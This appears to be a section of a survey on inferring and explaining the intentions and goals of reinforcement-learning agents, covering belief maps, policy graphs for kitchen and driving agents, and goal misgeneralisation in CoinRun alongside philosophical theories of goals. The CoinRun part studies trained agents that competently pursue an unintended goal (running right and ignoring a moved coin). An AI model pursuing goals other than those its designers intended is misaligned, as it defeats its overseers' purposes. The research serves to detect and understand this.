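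The results come from one game and one trained network per goal. Several participants said the task or the aids had confused them, and clearer instructions might have raised the scores, especially for the forecast and the map. The survey also had no attention checks after the opening questions.

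## Computing the purpose of an action: a simulated taxi and a driving agent

The people who watched the Ms. Pac-Man clips had to work out each agent's goal themselves, but other researchers have written programs to do this. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) record during training the outcomes behind an agent's Q-values. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) use only recordings of a finished agent's behaviour. The training record can exactly match the Q-values that determine the agent's actions, but only for small agents. Recordings of behaviour work for any agent, including a real car, but they can't distinguish what the agent aims at from what it regularly causes.

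### What a Q-value leaves out

A Q-value is a single total, so two very different futures can have the same Q-value. Yau and colleagues illustrate this with an agent at a junction that can go up or down and earns nothing for either move. It then earns 2 for repeating that move or 1 for switching direction, so going up twice and going down twice are both worth 2. Someone who knows only that the junction is worth 2 to the agent can't tell which route it expects to follow.

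Yau and colleagues conclude that when several policies are equally good, nobody can reliably recover the expected outcome from the Q-values after training. This rules out, for example, predicting what an agent will do from how earlier agents with similar Q-values behaved.

They also claim to have proved that no method applied after training could produce such explanations, but the example doesn't prove this. Someone who has the agent's whole table of Q-values and knows the layout can follow the highest values forward. Once the agent has gone up, they will correctly predict that it goes up again. They can't predict its move only at the junction, where the values are tied. They could also run the agent in a simulator and watch what it does.

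Yau and colleagues have good reason not to rely on simulation, because they want to know what an agent's training led it to expect, and simulation shows what the agent will do. They compare two blackjack-playing agents, one of which learned only from a small, fixed set of stored games. That agent overestimates how often drawing another card will make it go bust, so it stops too early. A simulator deals cards with the true odds, so it would show the agent stopping early but not the overestimate that causes it.

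### Recording expectations during training

The agents in these experiments learn by Q-learning or close relatives of it. In its simplest form, the agent stores a Q-value for every action in every state. After each move, it corrects the value of the move it has just made:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\Big(r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the move, and $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate shifts towards the new one. The discount $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. They count equally when $\gamma = 1$.

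Yau and colleagues add a second table, the belief map $\mathbf{H}$, and correct it at the same moments:

$$\mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\Big(\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s_{t+1},a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

For each starting state and action, the belief map has an entry for every move the agent could make later. The entry estimates how often the agent will make that move, with later moves counting for less if $\gamma$ is below 1. The term $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ adds one visit for the move just made. The action $a^*$ has the highest Q-value in the next state. If two actions tie, the map follows whichever one the program picked, a choice the Q-value doesn't record.

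The two tables agree in the sense that each Q-value equals the expected visits multiplied by their rewards and added up:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} \mathbf{H}(s,a)[s',a']\; R(s',a')$$

The proof follows training one update at a time. At the start, both tables contain only zeros, so the equation holds. Suppose it holds before some update. Multiplying the map's update by the rewards turns the added visit into $r_t$ and the next state's map into the next state's Q-value. The result is the Q-value's update, so the equation still holds. The proof assumes the reward depends only on the state and the action.

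Suppose the agent at the junction goes up twice on each of its first two trips, with $\alpha$ at one half and $\gamma$ at 1. The Q-value for first going up is now 0.5. The belief map for that action has 0.75 for the first move, which earns nothing, and 0.25 for the second, which earns 2. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results also gives 0.5. The true value is 2, so the map and the Q-value agree, but both are still wrong. After long training on both routes, the maps for going up and going down contain different moves, although both give a value of 2.

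### What the taxi expects

In the taxi task, a simulated car has to avoid obstacles, pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. The start, the passenger's location and the destination vary at random. Yau and colleagues draw the belief map over the streets, using one colour for squares the taxi is predicted to cross before the pickup and another for squares it is predicted to cross afterwards. The colour is stronger where the prediction is stronger.

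Early in a trip, the picture shows several possible routes overlaid, including the way out and the way back. As the taxi drives on, routes drop out until one shortest path to the goal remains.

The researchers also compare the maps for the taxi's best and second-best actions, showing which squares it expects to visit after only one of them and which it expects to visit either way. In one case, the two actions led to separate, equally good routes, as in the junction example. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was. Explaining why the taxi took one action "rather than" another, in Hilton's sense, requires this kind of comparison, which a single Q-value can't provide. The reward bars of the previous section break a Q-value down by kind of reward, while a belief map breaks it down by future state. Yau and colleagues point out that the two breakdowns could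 be combined.

A map of expected states includes every square along the way, but the taxi doesn't drive in order to cross each one. The rewards show which states matter. If turning left has the highest Q-value because of the reward for a later drop-off, then "it turned left in order to deliver the passenger" is a fair explanation of that value. The taxi doesn't use the map to choose its actions, though. It takes the action with the highest Q-value. The explanation therefore describes how training produced that value, and doesn't require the taxi to plan as it drives.

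For larger problems, the agent replaces its table of Q-values with a neural network, and Yau and colleagues train another network to estimate the belief map. The guarantee of agreement no longer holds, because the first step of the proof relies on starting from zeros and networks start from random numbers. The researchers expect the second network to become a good approximation with enough training. In the taxi comparison, its pictures were noticeably fuzzier but showed similar intentions.

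They warn that the method could attribute the wrong intention to an agent when used with networks, and that people could then hold the wrong party accountable after an accident. They give no figure for how often the networks' maps are wrong. They interpreted the maps themselves, so it's also unknown whether the maps would help anyone else predict what the taxi will do. The method suits small worlds that fit in a picture. For chess, they suggest mapping human concepts instead of positions, so that the explanation for a move might be that it leads to a pinned knight.

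### Turning recordings into a graph

Somebody who buys a self-driving car can't go back and record its training. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore assume that the analyst can see only what the agent does and what happens next. Their method has five steps:

1. Record the agent in many situations.
2. Choose a few features that matter, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead, and treat all situations with the same features as one state.
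3. Count how often the agent takes each action in each state, and how often each action leads to each next state. The result is a policy graph, with states as points and the counted probabilities on the arrows between them.
4. Write down desires that the agent might have. A desire $d$ consists of a set of states $S_d$ and an action $a_d$ that would fulfil it there.
5. For every state, calculate the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil each desire.

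*Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose goal is to recharge. The states are those in which its battery is low and it is near the charging port, and the action is docking.

The probability in the last step is the agent's intention, $I_d(s)$. The program adds up every path from the present state to the first fulfilment of the desire:

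$$I_d(s) = \sum_{p} P(p)\; P(a_d \mid \text{last state of } p)$$

$P(p)$ is the probability of following path $p$ from state $s$ to a state in $S_d$. The program calculates it by multiplying the probabilities along the arrows. This assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state.

### A road with three states

Suppose an analyst has recorded a car approaching a crossing 100 times, each time with someone walking towards the crossing. The analyst describes the recordings using three states: "approaching"; "person in front", when someone has stepped onto the crossing before the car gets there; and "past the crossing", where the recording ends.

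| State | Car's action | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching | Slowed (60 times) | Person in front 54 times, past the crossing 6 times |
| Approaching | Kept its speed (40 times) | Person in front 10 times, past the crossing 30 times |
| Person in front | Braked (48 times) | Past the crossing |
| Person in front | Steered around the person (16 times) | Past the crossing |

The analyst wants to know whether the car intends to let people cross, and defines the desire to do so as braking in the state "person in front". The car braked 48 of the 64 times it was in that state, so its intention there is 0.75. It reached that state 64 times out of 100 from "approaching", so its intention in "approaching" is 0.64 × 0.75, or 0.48. Its intention is zero once it has passed the crossing.

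The graph can also give a reason for an action. If the car slows while approaching, the intention rises from 0.48 to 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68. If it keeps its speed, the intention falls to about 0.19. The program's explanation would therefore be that the car slowed because slowing made it more likely to let the person cross.

Whether the program gives this explanation depends on the commitment threshold, the lowest probability at which the analyst will attribute an intention to the car. With a threshold of 0.5, the car has an intention only when someone is in front of it, and slowing down beforehand counts as unintentional. If the threshold is lowered to 0.4, the car has an intention in both states.

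Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use two measures to show the trade-off in choosing a threshold. Interpretability is the share of time for which the agent has some intention above the threshold. Reliability is the average probability that the agent will fulfil an intention the program has attributed to it. In the road example, a threshold of 0.5 gives an interpretability of 24% and a reliability of 75%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises interpretability to 62% but reduces reliability to 59%.

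### Cooks in a simulated kitchen

The main tests used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks in a shared kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and carry it on a dish to a serving counter. The researchers built each graph from 1500 games and tested three main desires: starting a soup, adding another onion and serving.

One kitchen has a counter down the middle that neither agent can cross. With a threshold of 0.5, the program attributed an intention to one agent 77% of the time, with a reliability of 91%. The other agent could reach neither the pots nor the serving counter, so none of the listed desires could explain what it did. In a cramped kitchen, the program attributed an intention only about 15% of the time to agents that specialised in serving.

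An agent that chose its actions at random also scored well on reliability. It sometimes reached a position where random moves would probably fulfil a desire by luck, and the program counted this as an intention. In the cramped kitchen, it spent less than 0.1% of its time in such positions, so its randomness was still evident from its low interpretability. High reliability alone is therefore no evidence of a purpose.

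Interpretability and reliability are both calculated from the graph, so they can look good even when the graph describes the agent badly. To check the graph itself, the researchers built a copy of the agent that chooses its actions with the graph's probabilities. In the divided kitchen, one pair of cooks averaged 108 points. When the graph's states left out the partner's position, the reported difference between the agent and its copy was also 108 points, so the copy apparently scored nothing. Including the partner's position almost removed the difference, yet both measures were much the same for these graphs. Testing the graph's predictions on recordings that weren't used to build it would be a better check.

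The graphs can still help people find faults. In one run, an agent holding soup stood beside the serving counter but didn't serve it. Instead, it kept turning and trying to interact with an onion on the counter between the cooks. The program showed a high intention to serve that the agent never fulfilled, so the researchers knew where to look. They suspect that in training the agent had never held soup while an onion was lying there.

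### Real streets

Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the method to 830 scenes of about 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from a car in city traffic. They described every moment by eleven features, such as the car's speed, its position in the lane and whether there was a crossing or a pedestrian ahead. The recordings don't label the car's actions, so the researchers inferred labels such as braking or turning left from its speed, acceleration and steering.

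Some scenes stop in the middle of a manoeuvre, so the researchers didn't try to infer destinations. Instead, they listed short-term desires, such as keeping to a lane, stopping at a stop sign and letting pedestrians cross, as well as unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign or accelerating towards a cyclist. They say they want to help people check whether a car drives legally, and they argue for explaining its behaviour by purposes partly on the basis of the finding that people like such explanations.

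"Desire" is a misleading word for the unsafe items. A car that accelerates with a pedestrian ahead is assigned an intention to ignore pedestrians, even if it had detected this one and calculated that he would be out of its way in time. The graph supports the claim that the car accelerates in such situations, which may be all a safety inspector needs at first, but it doesn't explain why the car does so.

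When the car brakes hard because another vehicle merges, Montese expects the method to explain that the car had a high intention to avoid collisions and that stopping achieved this. She plans to extend the method to agents with several intentions at once. It could then explain that the car had intended to change lanes safely and prioritised safety when the other vehicle appeared.

### What the intention number leaves unclear

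The analyst has to supply the list of desires. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues defend this by arguing that a purely statistical search for desires might find accidental patterns, and that somebody would still have to work out why an agent would want them. The method has an advantage over the inverse planning described earlier because a policy graph can leave behaviour unexplained if no listed desire reaches the threshold. In inverse planning, the probabilities of the listed goals always add up to one.

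The bigger danger is that too many desires will fit the agent's behaviour. Suppose a vehicle was behind the car on all 100 approaches to the crossing. An analyst could register a desire to hold up the traffic behind, again defined as braking in the state "person in front". Its intention values would be 0.75 and 0.48, the same as for letting people cross. The calculation can't distinguish an aim from a regular side effect, because it treats both as things the agent tends to bring about.

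The definition also fits poorly with desires that apply only in certain situations. On 36 of the 100 approaches, the car passed before the person reached the crossing. Nobody had to wait, but under the definition these cases lower the car's intention to let people cross. A car that chose streets without pedestrians would have almost no such intention, even if it would stop for any pedestrian it met.

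The simplified states can hide what the agent responded to. The nuScenes dataset doesn't record the colour of traffic lights, so Montese and colleagues treated every light as red. A car that correctly drives through a green light therefore appears to run a red one. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use a toy traffic light to show that choosing good states is hard even with full information. Merging green with yellow made the agent's actions look more predictable than merging red with yellow, although the agent earned its reward only by moving on green.

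The formula sets no deadline. A car that drives all day will almost certainly brake for somebody eventually, so its intention to do so should be close to 1 everywhere. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) likewise treats an intention as reaching a goal with no time limit. In practice, the graph program stops following a path once its probability drops below a cut-off, usually 0.0001. This acts as a hidden deadline, which comes sooner when there are many branching possibilities.

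Montese also objects that the number mixes how strongly an agent pursues an outcome with how easily it can achieve it. The probabilities on the arrows combine the agent's choices with the behaviour of everything else. In the road example, the car's intention on approach was 0.48. Suppose another car always slows and brakes for people, but drives on a road where people reach the crossing first only 48% of the time. Its intention would also be 0.48, although it does everything it can to let them cross.

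Her proposed fix, still in progress, is to also calculate the potential intention, which is the highest intention the agent could reach if it chose every action with that desire in mind. The first car's potential intention is 0.9, because it could always slow on approach and always brake when someone is in front, but its actual intention is 0.48, about half of that. The second car's potential intention is 0.48, so it already does as well as it can.

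The repair needs data on actions the agent rarely or never takes. If a car has never slowed before a crossing, the recordings can't show what slowing would have achieved. The repair also doesn't solve the problem of side effects, because a car that always brakes for people also delays the traffic behind it as much as it can.

### When tracking behaviour is enough to judge a decision

These objections matter less if an explanation only has to help people judge a decision. The philosopher John Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that an explanation can often do this without describing how the machine works inside. He thinks it should be framed roughly in terms of beliefs and desires, and should predict the machine's behaviour well, including in new cases.

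Zerilli starts from how people judge one another. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know that the council wished to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban would do so. They don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains. If a machine takes over a human's job and is about as hard to see into as a human brain, Zerilli sees no reason, other things being equal, to demand more of it.

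He also argues that the two conditions are sufficient. The form keeps an explanation short enough to understand, and accurate prediction shows that the reasons it gives did lead to the decision, since the same reasons should lead to the same decision if events were replayed. His clearest example is a network that had learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "It believed that snow means a wolf" lets anyone see that the classification was unjustified, without knowing which of the network's connections responded to snow.

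Zerilli names several situations in which people need to know more about how the system works:

- The explanation doesn't yet predict the system reliably.
- The system is so simple that it hardly makes decisions. A full account of it is then usually available anyway.
- The system relies on a connection that nobody can interpret. Zerilli's example of a puzzling one is a link between asthma and recovery from pneumonia. The likely reason is that doctors treat asthma patients more aggressively, but for some connections nobody can find a reason.
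- The system has malfunctioned, or engineers want to control or improve it.

The taxi with a table of Q-values easily meets Zerilli's conditions. Its belief map and rewards give the exact Q-values, and so predict every choice except ties. The blackjack agent is an even better case. It stops early because it overestimates the risk of going bust, and this explanation both predicts what it does and shows that its caution is unjustified. But both agents are simple enough for a complete account, so they don't show that a partial one would be enough. For the versions with neural networks, Zerilli would accept the loss of exact agreement as long as the explanations predict well, but nobody has measured whether they do.

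Policy graphs are closer to what he has in mind, because they leave out the agent's internal workings. They can be enough for judging whether a car obeys stop signs if the recorded features include everything legally relevant. Judging whether it obeys traffic lights won't be possible until the recorded features include the light's colour.

The difficulty is with desires, because a car's desire is often what is in dispute. Zerilli wrote mainly about systems that classify cases, such as a tool that scores prisoners for parole. He grants that such a tool has only the trivial desire to assign a score, so its beliefs explain nearly all of its behaviour. He also assumes that machines have no ulterior motives, but this is harder to assume of an agent that learned to pursue something by trial and error.

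Zerilli discusses a similar problem with beliefs. A parole tool might use age and criminal history but not race, and an explanation that cites race could still predict its scores because the three are correlated. He calls this explanation misleading in some measure, but still valuable. The car that brakes for a lamp rather than for pedestrians is a similar case. An inspector who relied on "it stopped to let her cross" to approve that car for other roads would make a serious mistake. Zerilli can reply that an explanation must also predict new cases, which this one doesn't. That is a fair reply, but to discover the failure, the inspector has to think of testing the car with the lamp off.

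The car at the crossing is a harder case because a judge would approve of braking "to let people cross" but condemn braking "to hold up the traffic behind". Both explanations have the form of a desire, and they predict the recorded stops equally well. To tell them apart, the analyst would need recordings of the car at crossings with nobody behind it.

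## A game player whose behaviour fits two goals

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studied agents that play a video game called CoinRun. On the training levels, the coin that earned the reward was always at the right-hand end, so "it runs right to get the coin" and "it runs right to reach the end" both fitted the trained agent's behaviour perfectly. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

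### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained neural networks to play from the screen image alone, on 100,000 computer-generated levels. With so many levels, an agent can't rely on memorised routes and has to learn to deal with obstacles wherever they appear.

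The agent kept these skills when the coin moved. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent stays competent in new surroundings but pursues a goal other than the intended one. An agent that got stuck or ran into enemies would merely be incompetent. The reward function wasn't at fault, because it still rewarded getting the coin and the agent scored badly on it.

Counting coins can hide the failure, because a coin often lies on the way to the end of a level. A later paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the new levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Langosco and colleagues similarly compared their agent with a player that could not see the coin, and found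 that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often. The coin may therefore have slightly influenced the agent, but neither comparison proves it.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour on the new levels, and moving it more often helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level. Their agent then coped with coins placed anywhere.

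This remedy requires someone to notice that the coin is always at the end of the level, and it works less well in some games. In a maze where a mouse had learned to find cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. The mouse kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

The 2023 paper describes another approach, a training method called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). An agent trained with ACE goes back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stays stuck. The ACE agent had kept learning in the new levels without any reward, so it had at least seen coins in other places.

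### Which goal the agent had instead

Running to the end of the level also fits more than one goal. The agent might be trying to move right or to reach the tall wall at the end. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right. "Move right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

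Part of the network does give the wall a high value, however. Networks like this contain an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic's estimates on 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the agent ran through the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor kept moving the agent forward.

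In another maze, the agent had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (in 102 runs, excluding those where the red line blocked its way). Training had never distinguished colour from shape, so neither choice was clearly the one the agent had been trained to make.

In a game with keys and chests, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, but keys were scarce during training. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

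### What makes a goal the agent's own

Philosophers disagree about what makes a goal belong to an agent, and their accounts differ widely on the case of the moved coin. The verdicts in this table come from applying four general accounts to CoinRun and are not the philosophers' own statements about the game.

| Philosopher | Condition for a goal | Coin always at the end | Coin moved |
|---|---|---|---|
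| Larry Wright | The behaviour occurs because it tends to bring about the goal | The coin | The coin, going by training; moving right, going by the single run |
| Daniel Dennett | The goal predicts the behaviour best | A tie | Moving right |
| Donald Davidson | A state that represents the goal causes the action | Unknown without looking inside | Probably not the coin, but perhaps no goal at all |
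| Scott Sehon | The goal makes sense of the action, without being a claim about its cause | A tie | Moving right |

Langosco and colleagues reach the verdict under Dennett's name independently, because they too identify the agent's goal by what it appears to optimise.

### Goals that come from training

Running right survived training because it led to the coin. It led to the end wall just as reliably, so past runs alone don't show which of the two mattered. The reward function does, because it gives a reward for touching the coin, wherever the coin is, and none for reaching the wall. By Wright's condition, the agent therefore ran right for the sake of the coin, and moving the coin later doesn't change how the habit formed.

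But "because" can also refer to a single run. The agent jumps at a particular moment because jumping lets it keep moving right, and it generally does so whether or not this brings it closer to the coin. On that reading, its goal is to move right.

Wright's condition is also too broad. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) repeats Boorse's counterexample of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak meets the condition, even though poisoning people is not its function.

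For a system to count as an agent, Butlin requires a more specific history, in which it learned to choose its outputs through a process that takes account of how those outputs affect its later situation and success. Reinforcement learning does this because it credits an action for rewards that arrive several steps later. The usual training of an image classifier doesn't, because the program gives the classifier the right answer for each picture, and the classifier's own answer doesn't affect which picture comes next.

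For Butlin, a system remains an agent after its training has ended, because its outputs still have the right history. A network that has only learned to imitate an agent isn't one. Suppose someone recorded which button the CoinRun agent pressed on every screen and trained a second network to press the same buttons. The copy would run past the moved coin as the original does, but by Butlin's account it would have no goal. Watching the two play wouldn't reveal this difference, and knowing about it wouldn't help someone who only wanted to predict where they will run.

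An account based on history can explain how an agent fails. Butlin compares goals with biological functions, which an organ can have but perform poorly, as a bad heart does. Applied to CoinRun, his account seems to favour the coin as the goal, so an agent that runs past it is failing at what it learned to do. If an agent's goal were whatever best fitted its latest behaviour, the agent could hardly ever fail.

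### The goal that predicts best

On the training levels, "get the coin" and "move right" predict the same behaviour, so Dennett's test gives no reason to prefer either, just as it can't determine what his simple thermostat regulates. Moving right may have been the agent's goal all along, since that goal also predicts what the agent would have done if the coin had moved, but nobody could have learned this by watching the training levels.

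An agent in new surroundings may also have no goal. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation therefore compares two explanations of an agent's path. In the first, an "agent" heads for one of many possible goals, with occasional random moves. In the second, a "device" follows a fixed rule that links each situation to an action. This comparison is close to adding "no goal" to the hypotheses in inverse planning.

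Langosco and colleagues tested the comparison on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led straight to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent's. The probability was only 0.07 for paths that imitated a player that had memorised one route and moved randomly until it came across it. The method can therefore distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from pursuing none, at least in a world small enough to list every destination. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds.

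### Causes inside the agent

*Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popa, 2021) illustrates the causal theory with someone who takes coffee from a cupboard. The person's desire for a cup of coffee and belief that there is coffee in the cupboard together cause the action. For the CoinRun agent, a causal theorist would have to find a state of the network that represents the coin, or the right-hand end, and makes the agent run.

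The critic's high estimate at the wall resembles a desire to be there, but it can't be what makes the agent run on, because the estimate falls as the agent runs straight through the wall. The critic helped shape the actor during training, but Davidson's condition concerns what causes the present action.

The actor may not represent a destination. A rule such as "press right, and jump if something is in the way" would produce much the same runs. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation can occur without the network learning an internal optimisation process, and that their experiments don't demonstrate that it learned one. The agent's behaviour when the coin is moved is good evidence that no representation of the coin controls the agent, but it can't show what controls the agent instead.

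None of this would matter on Sehon's view, since a goal explanation makes no claim about causes. To the objection that a purely causal theory is simpler, Sehon replies, in a passage Popa quotes, that simplicity is no argument against keeping goals as a separate kind of explanation if nobody has found a way to reduce them to causes. On his account, the CoinRun agent's goal would probably be to move right, because that goal makes the best sense of everything the agent does. An engineer who asks what produced the run would still need another explanation.

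A philosopher could also accept Sehon's view of people and deny that it covers machines. Popa discusses von Wright's "quasi-teleological" explanations, such as that of a butterfly whose colours protect it from predators. A causal history fully accounts for the colours, even though avoiding predators sounds like their purpose. One could say the same of a trained network that runs to the right.

### The designers' goal

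Popa herself attributes an AI system's goal to the people who research, design and approve it. The system may set itself sub-goals, but these serve a purpose that humans chose. She accepts that such a system can have agency in a minimal sense, because it acts by itself and according to a goal, even though the goal isn't its own.

Popa's main concern is responsibility. She considers a planetary rover that learns to explore and then falls into a hole. Someone who looks only at what the rover learned may conclude that nobody is responsible for the fall. She replies that the rover was supposed to explore the planet, so its designers should have prepared for such accidents. By the same reasoning, the CoinRun agent fails to do what its designers wanted when it misses the coin, and they are responsible for explaining the failure.

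It isn't obvious which human goal to cite, though. The game rewards coins, but Langosco and colleagues were looking for agents that would go wrong, such as one that ran past the coin. The designers' goal is also a poor guide to behaviour. An agent that saw moved coins in 2% of its training levels behaves differently on the new levels from one that never saw any, even if the same people designed both for the same purpose.

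### Scoring a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), expresses how much better one can predict an agent by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The calculation has four steps:

1. Write the goal as a utility function $U$, which gives every outcome a value.
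2. For each possible level of success at that goal, find the policy that achieves this level but is otherwise as random as possible. The randomness keeps the model from assuming anything beyond the goal and the level of success.
3. Choose the policy that best predicts the agent's real actions.
4. Subtract the score that random guessing would get.

For a game in which an agent moves step by step, this comes to

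$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_{U,\beta}(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average over the runs it produces. The model $\pi_{U,\beta}$ gives the probability of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ for something that pursues $U$, where $\beta$ works as it does in inverse planning. $|A|$ is the number of available actions. Each term in the sum is a weight of evidence for the goal over random movement.

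MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and makes one move. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model also goes towards it 80% of the time, and the score for wanting cheese is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 (ln 2), the highest possible score for a single choice between two actions. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change either score.

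A five-square corridor can stand in for CoinRun. The agent starts on the middle square and makes two moves, each to the left or the right. The coin lies at the right-hand end, and the agent always goes right twice. There are four possible routes, so choosing moves at random gives this one a probability of 1/4. An agent that perfectly pursued either the coin or the right-hand end would take this route with probability 1. Both goals therefore score ln 1 − ln (1/4), or about 1.39.

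Now suppose the coin is at the left-hand end in half of the levels. The agent can see it but still goes right twice. The right-hand end still scores 1.39. The agent gets the coin half the time, so the best model does too, taking the route to the coin with probability 1/2 and each of the other three routes with probability 1/6.

Compared with random guessing, the model gives the agent's route twice the probability when the coin is on the right and two thirds of the probability when the coin is on the left. The score is the average of ln 2 and ln (2/3), or 0.14. It is above zero because going right twice gets the coin in half of the levels, whereas random moves would get it in a quarter.

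| Levels with the coin on the left | Score for the right-hand end | Score for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 2% | 1.39 | 1.27 |
| 50% | 1.39 | 0.14 |
| All | 1.39 | 0.29 |

If the coin moves in only 2% of the corridor test levels, a trained agent's MEG score hardly falls, even though the agent misses every moved coin. MEG averages over the situations the agent encounters, so a rare situation has little effect on the score even when it is the only one that distinguishes two goals. In CoinRun, however, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels was enough to change what the agent learned.

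In the last row, an agent that never gets the coin scores higher than one that gets it half the time, because $\beta$ can be negative, which describes an agent that works against the goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that reliably avoiding an outcome is no more likely to be an accident than reliably achieving it. They add that anyone who dislikes this result could give such scores a minus sign.

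They also prove that if one variable fully determines another, an agent is at least as goal-directed towards the first as towards the second. In the training corridor, the agent's final square determines whether it gets the coin. In an analysis of those levels alone, the square would therefore score at least as high as the coin, even for an agent that would have followed the coin anywhere.

### A wrong goal or a wrong belief

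The corridor scores depend on the assumption that the agent knows where the coin is. An agent that wanted the coin but believed it was always at the right-hand end would also go right twice. Training might well produce this belief, since the coin had never been anywhere else.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes a system's goals and beliefs together, using a "teleo-environment". This is an imagined environment that receives the system's actions and sends back what the system's sensors detect. At every step it also registers whether the goal has been achieved, but the system can't see this signal. An observer may attribute the corresponding goal and beliefs to the system if its behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

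Many attributions usually fit the same system. In one teleo-environment for the corridor agent, it succeeds by reaching the right-hand end, wherever the coin is. In another, it succeeds by touching the coin, but the coin is always at the right-hand end and what appears on the left is a decoy. Going right twice is the best policy in both. Going right after the coin has been moved is therefore evidence against wanting the coin only if the agent also believes what it sees.

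McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For instance, in an environment where the system succeeds whatever it does, every behaviour is optimal. They also prove that an interpretation can fully determine a system's behaviour if and only if that behaviour involves no randomness.

The beliefs in these interpretations can also differ from what a neutral onlooker would conclude. A system that needs to succeed only once has nothing to gain in situations where it has already succeeded, so its best actions are those that suit the situations where it hasn't. McGregor and colleagues show that one can always describe such a system as updating its beliefs on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded, even if it has.

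An observer can always maintain that the agent's goal is the coin by supposing that the agent has a suitable false belief. The belief that the coin is at the end wall explains why the agent runs past a coin elsewhere. To explain why it then ran through the permeable wall, the observer has to suppose that it now believed the coin was even further right. Dennett's objection to ascribing beliefs to a lectern applies here, because the observer makes up these beliefs to fit what the agent has already done. The goal "move right" predicted both results without them.

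### Goals that nobody thought to test

When the coin is on the left in half of the levels, an analyst who tested only the coin as a goal would give the corridor agent a score of 0.14. She might conclude that it has hardly any goal, although it scores the maximum for reaching the right-hand end. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that a low score may only mean that nobody has tested the right goal, so it is not evidence that a system lacks goals.

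Allowing every possible goal creates the opposite problem. An agent that never acts randomly gets the highest score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs. For example, the car that braked after every eighth move would score perfectly on the goal of braking after every eighth move. To avoid such empty results, MacDermott and colleagues suggest testing only goals about the state of the world, not the agent's own actions.

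Within those limits, a program can search for the goal. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a 4-by-10 grid world with a cliff along one side. They widened the goal from one square to four and calculated the best policy each time. The policy's score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But when a small neural network searched for the goal that fitted best, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal limited to those squares predicted it better than the official one.

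The search isn't guaranteed to find the best goal. With a single goal square, it averaged 34.3, less than the official goal's 37.8. The method also requires running different policies in the agent's world, so it couldn't be applied to the street recordings used for policy graphs.

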